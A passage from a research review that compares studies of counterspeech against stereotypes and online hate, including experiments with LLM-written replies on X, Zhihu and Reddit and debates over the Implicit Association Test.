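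The mismatch could also favour one strategy. Two of the five counter-facts are about paid work: one gives women's share of the labour force, and the other, a reply about science, gives their share of the life sciences workforce. None of the broadening universals mentions jobs. If counter-facts did lower some people's D-scores more than broadening universals did, the reason could be that these two mention women and careers together. Counter-facts about driving and emotion alone might have had no effect. The researchers would need a broadening universal about work, such as "Anyone can depend on a partner's salary", to separate the effect of strategy from that of subject.

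The broadening replies were also poor examples of their strategy. Only two of the five, those about emotional instability and dependence, state that people of any gender can have the trait. The replies about assertiveness and driving say that these vary from person to person, and the garbled reply about science disputes a different stereotype. Four of the five also condemn stereotyping, for example with "let's leave stereotypes in the past" or the hashtag #BreakTheStereotype, while only one of the counter-facts does. The experiment therefore compared facts with a mixture of broadening and denouncement.

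Some of the counter-facts have flaws that earlier research would have predicted. "Women are just as assertive as men" has the form that Chestnut and Markman criticised for making one gender the standard. The reply about driving says in one sentence that women are just as safe as men and that they have fewer accidents.

Another weakness is that nobody checked the facts in the replies. The breadwinner figure looks like an estimate for American mothers that ChatGPT turned into a claim about all households. Two other replies deny any difference between men and women in emotional stability or assertiveness. Large personality surveys usually find differences in both, with women reporting somewhat more negative emotion and somewhat less assertiveness on average. These differences don't justify calling women unstable, but a reader who knows of them could easily dismiss the reply. Accurate replies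 might have worked better, and even if they had only worked equally well, the effect wouldn't have depended on misleading anyone.

### Readers' opinions of the replies

Participants in the two reply groups rated how much they enjoyed the replies and how effective they thought the replies were at challenging gender stereotypes, again from 0 to 100.

| Strategy | Enjoyment | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
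| Broadening universals | 66 | 63 |
| Counter-facts | 64 | 64 |

Readers gave fairly good marks to replies that had no significant effect on them as a group. They also rated the two strategies almost equally, whereas the earlier raters had scored the same counter-facts clearly higher than the same broadening universals (about 68 versus 57 when converted to a 100-point scale). Counter-facts may have scored higher then partly because those raters saw many strategies side by side, while these readers saw only one.

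Women rated both strategies higher than men did. Participants aged 35 or younger gave lower ratings than older ones, and their lowest rating was for how much they enjoyed the counter-facts. People with more explicit bias enjoyed the replies less and thought them less effective, with correlations of −0.25 and −0.28. Implicit bias had practically no correlation with either rating (−0.04 and −0.02).

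Kiritchenko and colleagues conclude from these results that perceived and actual effectiveness don't align. Their data do show that a reply can get a decent rating without having a measurable effect. The correlation of −0.02 is weaker support for their conclusion than it seems, because it relates the ratings to how biased people were after reading, not to how much their bias had changed. Someone who started with strong bias and lost a little of it could rate the reply highly and still have a high D-score.

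The experiment also can't show whether ratings are useful for ranking strategies, because it tested only two, both rated near the top. To find out, the researchers would have to run the same test on a strategy that raters disliked, such as humour. If humour made readers more biased while facts had no effect, ratings would still help rule out bad replies.

### What a change in the score would mean

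Even a reliable fall in D-scores would not show that readers had become less prejudiced. Women in the control group had a higher average D-score than men (0.55 and 0.42, p=0.01) but less explicit bias (14 and 22 out of 100, p=0.0002). Within each gender, the two measures were uncorrelated. Earlier studies of doctors also found more implicit gender bias in women. This may be because the test picks up what people see around them, including in their own families, as well as what they think is right. A woman who does most of the childcare may link women with family more quickly without believing that women should do most of it.

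"Implicit" doesn't necessarily mean unconscious. Goedderz, Rahmani Azad and Hahn, in *Awareness of Implicit Attitudes Revisited*, build on an earlier finding that people can predict the pattern of their own results for five pairs of social groups. The scores also depend on more than associations. *Twenty Years After Implicit Association Test* (2022) mentions people's ability to suppress a biased response and tricks that make sorting the words simpler. Reading about sexism just before the test could make some participants more careful, which would shift their scores even if their associations stayed the same.

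Most recent research on whether the scores predict behaviour concerns race. In *On the relationship between indirect measures of Black versus White racial attitudes* (2026), Axt, Connor and colleagues brought together researchers who disagreed about implicit measures and tested 2,114 white Americans. Participants took several implicit tests, answered direct questions about their racial attitudes and completed laboratory tasks that measured discrimination. The direct questions explained about 45% of the differences in behaviour, and the implicit tests explained about 2.5% beyond that.

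Critics think even 2.5% is too high. Feraco (2025), in *On the predictive power of implicit measures of racial attitudes*, reanalysed the data with a statistical model in which one general racial attitude influences both kinds of measure. In that model, the implicit tests no longer made a significant separate contribution (p=0.23). Replication Index's *Is the Implicit Association Test Too Big To Fail?* (2025) objects that only two of the four implicit tests contributed much to the shared "implicit" factor, and that both were versions of the IAT. The factor could therefore reflect an attitude or just skill at sorting words quickly. Under one alternative set of assumptions, the correlation between implicit and explicit attitudes rises from 0.41 to about 0.74, which would leave much less implicit bias that is distinct from explicit attitudes.

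There is also evidence in the test's favour. Morehouse and Banaji (2024), in *The Science of Implicit Race Bias*, point out that regions with higher average scores also differ in socially important outcomes. Averaging over many people removes much of the noise in individual scores, which also helps an experiment that compares group averages. Phipps, Hagger and Hamilton (2025), in *Relative effects of implicit and explicit attitudes on behavior*, pooled 1,108 studies on many topics and found that implicit attitudes had a small independent effect on behaviour, though explicit attitudes had a larger one.

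The test also predicts behaviour better when the two match closely. Kurdi, Seitchik and colleagues (2018) found an average correlation of 0.37 in studies that combined a close match with other favourable design features, and only 0.02 in studies that scored low on all of them. A test about careers and family might help predict who gets a promotion, but it probably predicts very little about who gets to drive.

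These studies compare the behaviour of people with higher and lower scores, so they don't show whether lowering someone's score changes their behaviour. Forscher and colleagues found in 2019 that changes in implicit measures didn't account for changes in behaviour. Counter-facts could therefore lower older readers' D-scores, as the experiment tentatively suggests, without affecting how those readers treat women.

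Measuring a decision directly would avoid much of this dispute. *Interventions to Reduce Implicit Bias in High-Stakes Professional Judgements* (2025), a systematic review, covers four studies that tried to change automatic associations before a professional decision. Counter-stereotype training didn't reliably reduce gender bias in choosing job candidates and sometimes overcorrected. The only success was in a hiring simulation where participants completed sentences about Arab people of the form "Whereas some…, other…". They then showed no bias in rating, ranking or choosing candidates for interview, apparently because the exercise had made them see Arab people as more varied. The exercise resembles the strategy Mun and colleagues call BROAD, which claims that a group's members differ from one another as much as other people do, but completing such sentences takes more thought than reading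 a reply.

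## Tests on the authors of hateful posts and on bystanders

A more direct way to test a reply is to post it under a real message and watch what people do. Several research teams have done this on Twitter (now X). They counted how many authors deleted their message and how much hate the authors posted afterwards, so the results don't depend on a timed sorting task. But they studied replies to hate speech, which is harsher than most stereotyping, and none tested counter-facts or broadening universals, the two strategies in the experiment on readers' implicit bias.

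### Tailored and generic replies on X

Bär, Maarouf and Feuerriegel (2024), in *Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech*, tested whether replies that a model writes after reading a hateful post work better than a fixed message. In June and July 2024 they searched X for slurs and other keywords, mostly about religious and ethnic groups, checked the results by hand, and found 2,778 people who had posted something hateful. Some accounts later went private, were removed from the platform or opted out of the study, which left 2,664.

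The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five conditions. One group got no reply. The other four got replies that were either generic or tailored to the post, and that either used empathy or warned of consequences. People had written the generic replies in advance, five for each strategy, and these did not refer to the post's content. Llama 3 70B, an open model from 2024, wrote the tailored replies using the post's text as input.

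The empathy and warning strategies here differ from the strategies with the same names among the eleven. Empathy here means empathy for the group under attack, so it is closest to perspective-taking among the eleven. In the ChatGPT studies, it meant sympathy for the person who holds the stereotype. The warnings here concern the author's personal and professional life, whereas ChatGPT had mostly warned of harm to the group. The raters' opinions of empathy and warnings in 2023 and 2024 are therefore a poor guide to the likely effects of these replies.

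The prompt for tailored replies gives the model the role of a social media user who counters hate speech, then defines counterspeech and the strategy. The reply must be two or three sentences, 30 to 40 words in total, without hashtags or emojis. Before writing, the model has to consider why the post is harmful, its context, and either how its targets feel or what the post's author might suffer. The researchers checked the tone of each reply and posted it from an account that looked like an ordinary user's, with a unisex name and a history of harmless posts about topics such as sunsets.

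Two weeks later they checked whether the author had deleted the post. They also collected up to 100 of the author's latest posts from those two weeks, used a classifier to count the hateful ones, and compared their average toxicity with that of earlier posts.

| Reply | Authors who deleted the post | Hateful posts afterwards | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.13% | 9.07 | +3.44% |
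| Generic empathy | 3.94% | 9.20 | +2.99% |
| Tailored empathy | 3.74% | 8.18 | +9.74% |
| Generic warning | 7.72% | 8.04 | +1.88% |
| Tailored warning | 5.21% | 9.16 | +4.54% |

Bär and colleagues then adjusted the comparisons for earlier hateful posts, earlier toxicity and features of the account such as its age. Only the generic warning clearly succeeded, as people who received it posted 1.03 fewer hateful posts than those who got no reply (p=0.022). Tailored empathy lowered the deletion rate by 2.89 percentage points (p=0.035). Generic empathy lowered it by 2.62 points (p=0.055), so the drop probably had more to do with empathy than with the model.

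The evidence against the model therefore comes from two direct comparisons. People who got a tailored warning posted 0.84 more hateful posts than people who got a generic one (p=0.032). Toxicity rose by 2.80 points more after tailored empathy than after generic empathy (p=0.048). The table shows a much larger toxicity gap between the two empathy groups, 6.75 points, so much of that gap reflects differences that existed before anyone replied.

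These results are weaker than the paper's title suggests. The researchers compared each of four replies with the control group on three outcomes and made six more direct comparisons, for eighteen tests in all. By chance alone, about one of the eighteen would have a p-value below 0.05, and four did. None of the four would remain significant after a strict correction for that many tests. Two of them also depend on the same group, the people who got a generic warning. If that group happened to be unusually calm, the generic warning would look effective and the tailored one would look harmful by comparison. When the researchers allowed for different reactions among paying subscribers to X, the difference between the two warnings was no longer significant (p=0.107).

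The two kinds of text also differ in more than tailoring. A person wrote the fixed text, while Llama wrote the tailored text and was prompted to explain the harm and stay "respectful and constructive", which may have softened its warnings. A fixed message written by Llama would have helped to separate the effect of tailoring from the effect of a machine's style.

### Earlier results with replies written by people

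The finding on empathy contradicts the best-known earlier experiment. Hangartner, Gennaro and colleagues (2021), in *Empathy-based counterspeech can reduce racist hate speech*, replied to xenophobic or racist tweets in the winter of 2020–21, again from accounts that looked neutral. They tested three strategies on 1,350 people, with all the replies written by humans:

- Empathy, such as a message that language like the author's really hurts African Americans.
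- A warning that the author's friends and family could see the tweet too.
- Humour, in the form of an animal picture with a caption such as "Please stop tweeting".

Empathy raised the share of people who deleted the tweet by 8.4 percentage points (p=0.009, or 0.053 after correcting for multiple tests). Over the next four weeks, people in the empathy group sent 1.3 fewer xenophobic tweets than the control group (p=0.056). Warnings and humour had no significant effect on any of the six outcomes.

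Immigration Policy Lab's *Empathy Helps Counter Hate Speech*, a summary from the team's own laboratory, presents the second result as around one third fewer racist or xenophobic posts. The margin of error ranges from almost no reduction to a reduction of about two thirds. People in the empathy group also sent about 92 fewer tweets of all kinds, and the xenophobic share of their tweets didn't change significantly, so they may have just used Twitter less for a while. Bär and colleagues could easily have missed an effect like that, because they looked at no more than 100 posts per person.

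A year later, some of the same researchers ran another experiment, with 2,102 people. *Counterspeech encouraging users to adopt the perspective of minority groups* (Gennaro, Derksen and colleagues, 2025) compared three replies that conveyed the target's point of view. One asked authors to imagine belonging to the group, one asked them to remember the last time someone attacked them on Twitter, and one said that a friend from the group found such tweets hurtful. Together these replies raised the deletion rate from 5.1% to 8.7% (p=0.003, corrected 0.012), the most solid result of the three field experiments. With a fourth reply, which expressed disapproval of the language, the rate was 6.6%, not significantly different from no reply. The differences between the three perspective messages were too small to rank them.

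The table compares the human-written empathy or perspective replies in the three experiments. The margins of error are rough calculations from the published results.

| | Hangartner and colleagues | Gennaro and colleagues | Bär and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | November 2020 to January 2021 | November 2021 to January 2022 | June to July 2024 |
| Change in deletion rate | +8.4 points (±6) | +3.6 points (±2) | −2.6 points (±3) |
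| Accounts suspended or made private | 15% | 11% | 4% |

The ranges for the first two experiments don't overlap with the range for the third, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Bär and colleagues suggest that X, which Elon Musk bought between the second and third experiments, has become more hostile and that people who post hate there face fewer repercussions. People who no longer expect to be suspended have less reason to delete anything. The last row of the table fits this explanation, since far fewer accounts disappeared in 2024 than in the earlier experiments, even allowing for the shorter follow-up (two weeks instead of four).

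The wording may have mattered too, since the earlier replies named the group that the tweet had attacked, while the generic replies of 2024 had no connection to the post. But the tailored replies addressed the post and lowered the deletion rate as much as the generic ones.

The two studies also differ on warnings, which had no measurable effect in the 2020 study but were the only strategy that worked in the 2024 study. *Understanding Counterspeech for Online Harm Mitigation* (2023), a review of the field, concluded that results depend heavily on the study design, the outcome measured, the speaker, the target and the strategy. In some of the studies it reviewed, counterspeech reduced hate, and in others it provoked more. A platform would take a considerable risk by choosing a strategy based on any one of these experiments.

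### Likes from bystanders

Gennaro and colleagues also measured what other users did, which matters because bystanders are easier to persuade than the people who post hate. Over four weeks, tweets without a reply averaged 1.98 likes, compared with 0.91 for tweets that got one of the perspective replies (p=0.040, or 0.080 after correction). Tweets that got a disapproving reply averaged 1.50 likes, which was not significantly lower than tweets without a reply. Retweets also fell, but not significantly.

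Deletions account for part of the drop in likes, since nobody can like a deleted tweet. But only about four more tweets in every hundred were deleted after a perspective reply, so deletion explains less than a tenth of the drop unless those tweets were unusually popular. Some bystanders apparently decided not to like a tweet after seeing that someone had objected to it.

The researchers received 418 answers from people who had written hateful posts. They classified only 13 as apologies, 180 as attacks or repetitions of the original message, and 225 as neutral. Hostile answers were no more common under one strategy than another.

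A much larger study, *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions*, examined existing conversations instead of adding replies. It covers more than 130,000 German Twitter discussions over four years from 2015. Hate and toxicity were lowest after people gave a plain opinion without insults, even if they offered no facts. Sarcasm sometimes helped too, especially when organised extremist groups were present. These are correlations, and calm replies may be more common in discussions that are already calming down. Still, none of the eleven strategy instructions is to give a plain opinion, and that instruction would be easy to add.

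### A bot that answers in eight ways

Field experiments can test only a few strategies at a time. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Echoes of Norms*, tested eight in a laboratory study, with bystanders as the audience. They reduced the many published lists of strategies to three choices:

| Choice | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence type | Question | Statement or exclamation |
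| Tone | Positive: friendly or polite | Negative: sarcastic or sharply critical |
| Intent | Cognitive: facts, contradictions, warnings of consequences | Affective: denouncing the speaker, supporting the target |

Combining the options gives eight strategies. Most of the eleven strategies fit into this scheme, though some placements are not obvious. Warnings count as cognitive because they supply information, while denouncement counts as affective because it is meant to shame the speaker.

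GPT-5 wrote the replies from a prompt that defined the strategy and included eight fixed examples. Two of the researchers checked every reply and had the model rewrite those that broke any of the three requirements. For instance, they rejected a reply that ended with a statement because it was supposed to be only a question. Neither ChatGPT study checked as strictly whether the replies followed the strategy.

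The replies were to 27 posts about gender, race, region and occupation from Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. The posts included claims that Koreans are stingy and Asian Americans are weak, so they were much closer to ordinary stereotypes than the slurs on X were. The participants were 52 Chinese speakers aged 18 to 27, nearly all of them students. The researchers chose people who were interested in such topics but usually stayed silent and didn't endorse hate. Each participant picked eight posts on a copy of the site and saw a different strategy under each. The replies came from "Civilbot", which was labeled as the platform's own bot.

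Participants found the bot moderately credible (3.33 out of 5) but thought its reasons were rather weak (2.84). Cognitive replies scored higher than affective ones on argument quality and on how far participants accepted the argument (p<0.001 for each). The advantage in quality was clear when the tone was positive but not significant when it was negative. Polite emotional questions, such as an appeal to consider someone's feelings, did worse than most other strategies and got the fewest likes.

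The advantage of cognitive replies agrees with the 2024 ratings, in which counter-facts did well and denouncement did poorly. Nobody seems to have checked GPT-5's facts, though, and several participants said they had learned laws, theories or statistics from the bot. If any of those were wrong, the cognitive replies, which were the most persuasive, would also have misinformed more people than the other strategies did.

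Strategy had no significant effect on participants' confidence in answering hate or their willingness to join the discussion. Wang and colleagues nevertheless write that tone shaped behaviour more than perception. Their test doesn't support this (p=0.198), so the claim rests on average scores and interviews.

The interviews suggest why the overall effect was small. Some participants took a good reply as a model for their own, while others felt they no longer needed to say anything. When a reply was poor, some were discouraged because they thought that if an AI couldn't answer the post, they couldn't either, while others were provoked into correcting it. Because some of these reactions encourage people to reply and others discourage them, the average would change little even if the bot strongly affected individuals. The study also had no group that saw the posts without a bot, so even the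 small average rise in confidence is hard to attribute to the replies.

### Giving the model the whole conversation

In July 2026, Cima, Miaschi and colleagues (2026) reported a more favourable result for tailoring in *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech*. They used LLaMA2-13B, a model from 2023, and 128 toxic comments from five Reddit forums about American politics. They supplied context in the prompt and through further training. The prompt could include up to two earlier messages from the thread, ten previous comments by the same user, or a summary of that user's style and interests. The further training used either existing counterspeech or ordinary Reddit conversations.

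The researchers chose seven of 36 combinations for human evaluation, including the unmodified model with no context. Crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk judged the replies. One group of 2,444 saw only the comment and the reply, and another group of 2,353 also saw information about the thread and the author. They rated how relevant, adequate, truthful and artificial each reply was, and how likely it was to make the author more civil and to bring the conversation back to civility.

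| Context in the prompt | Further training | Average length (tokens) | Replies that don't read as moderation | Rating compared with no context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 56 | 0% | (baseline) |
| Thread | None | 59 | 0% | Similar or better |
| Thread and author's comments | None | 74 | 0% | Similar or better |
| None | Counterspeech and Reddit | 19 | 81% | Worse |
| Author's comments | Reddit interventions | 12 | 36% | Worse |
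| Author's comments | Counterspeech and Reddit interventions | 14 | 66% | Worse |
| Thread and author's comments | Counterspeech and Reddit | 17 | 91% | Worse |

Only two of the six modified versions beat the generic replies on any measure that matters. The version with the thread and the author's comments did significantly better on adequacy and on persuading the author, among judges who saw no context. The version with the thread alone did significantly better on persuading the author, among judges who saw the context. Most other differences in favour of these two versions were not significant. With over 2,300 judges in each group, even small differences would normally reach significance, so the true advantage is probably slight.

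Further training harmed the models' replies far more than context improved them. The models in the third and last rows of the table got exactly the same information, yet one always wrote something recognisable as moderation and the other hardly ever did. Models trained on Reddit conversations had learned to write like Reddit users. The human evaluation included two of these models, and 9% to 13% of their replies were themselves toxic.

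Length may again have helped the three best versions, whose replies were three to six times as long as those of the other versions. The version with the most context wrote the longest replies. *Deconstructing Stereotypes* had the same problem when it added labels to its prompts.

### Why the studies disagree about tailoring

Bär and colleagues found that tailored replies did worse than generic ones, but Cima and colleagues found that some tailored replies did better. The table compares these two studies with the bot study.

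| | Bär and colleagues | Cima and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 3 70B | LLaMA2-13B | GPT-5 |
| People tested | Authors of hateful posts | Crowd workers | Bystanders who usually stay silent |
| Outcome | Deletions and later posts | Ratings | Ratings and stated willingness to act |
| "Generic" reply | Fixed message by a person | Model's reply to the comment alone | None |
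| "Contextualised" reply | Model's reply to the post alone | Model's reply to the comment, thread and author's history | Not compared |
| Best result | Generic warning | Context in the prompt, no further training | Cognitive reply in a positive tone |

Much of the disagreement comes from how the studies define their terms. A reply that a model writes from the hateful message alone counts as contextualised in the X experiment and as generic in the Reddit study. The X experiment never gave the model a thread or an author's history, and the Reddit study never tested a fixed message, so both results could be right. A fixed warning might work better than a model's reply to the post, and that reply might improve a little if the model could also see the rest of the conversation.

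The choice of model is unlikely to explain the poor results on X. Llama 3 70B is newer and much larger than LLaMA2-13B, so it should have done better. Bär and colleagues also tried GPT-4 and saw no qualitative difference in the replies. Neither study shows whether the models of late 2026 would do better.

The outcome and the audience are more likely explanations, but both differed between the tests. The crowd workers predicted how someone else would react, while the people on X were reacting to public criticism of themselves. A reply that deals with exactly what the author said may for that reason win an observer's admiration and the author's resentment. As in the experiment on implicit bias, decent ratings don't necessarily mean a measurable effect, so ratings alone are weak evidence that tailoring works. Cima and colleagues make the same point about their own results.

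Crowd workers could rate the replies from the X experiment at little cost. If they preferred the tailored warnings to the generic ones, their ratings would have favored the less effective replies. If they preferred the generic ones, the two studies would agree more than they seem to, and the remaining question would be how much a thread or a history adds. A more expensive test would be to post replies with and without that context and count deletions.

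### Telling people that a machine wrote the reply

The researchers in the X experiment didn't tell participants that a model had written the tailored replies until a debriefing at the end. They suspect that some people noticed anyway and felt deceived, especially by empathy from a machine. This is a guess, because they didn't ask anyone whether a reply looked machine-written.

The Reddit study offers some evidence against it. Crowd workers found the replies from the models without further training more artificial than the others, but also more adequate and more persuasive. These workers were onlookers, though, and the person a reply criticises may be less willing to overlook artificial wording.

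Civilbot's participants all knew that they were reading a bot's replies, and their reactions depended on the strategy. Several thought that people would be less inclined to argue with a bot, and some trusted it as an objective voice for the community's rules. But some found statements of solidarity such as "I stand with" a group empty, because a program can't stand with anyone. Others disliked it when the bot said "I", or felt uneasy when it was sarcastic, because a machine was attacking a human. When participants wrote their own replies, they tended to choose a negative tone.

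These comments suggest that disclosing that a reply comes from a bot weakens affective strategies more than cognitive ones. A statistic is equally true whether a bot or a person cites it, but sympathy depends on someone feeling it. The ratings are consistent with this idea but don't prove it, since cognitive replies might also have been rated higher under a human name. The tag also presented Civilbot as an official part of the platform, so some of its authority may have come from that rather than from being a machine.

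None of the three studies showed people two versions of the same reply, one labeled as written by a bot and one apparently from a person. This simple comparison would show whether disclosing that a bot wrote the reply changes which strategy works best. Until it is done, hiding the bot's authorship has no proven benefit, and Cima and colleagues list transparency about AI involvement among the safeguards that any real use should have.

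### From hate speech to stereotypes

Some of these results should carry over to stereotypes better than others, and the results on deletion probably carry over badly. Someone who has posted a slur may worry about being suspended or about what their family will think, but "Women do not drive well" breaks no rule, and plenty of people would say it under their own name. The most successful reply on X warned that the post could damage the author's career, which would sound absurd as a response to that remark.

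Perspective replies don't depend on a threat, so they are more likely to work against stereotypes. But "Consider how hurtful it would be" assumes that the author can see why the remark hurts. That is harder with a generalization about driving than with a slur, and harder still with a compliment such as "Women are natural caretakers". The drop in likes may transfer best, since it only requires bystanders to notice an objection.

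Participants in the bot study also warned against answering too harshly. When a post expressed a mild opinion, some felt the reply was excessive, and one said it "really felt like attacking someone". Another imagined being the post's author and feeling wronged by a bot that assumed bad intentions. Denouncement seems especially likely to cause this reaction, because it accuses speakers even when they meant no harm.

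The field experiments also leave out gender almost entirely. All three used posts about ethnic, religious or immigrant groups, whereas the larger rating study and the experiment on implicit bias used only gender stereotypes. The strategies with the best ratings have therefore never been tested on people who wrote real posts. Those that have been tested this way worked on one occasion and failed on another.
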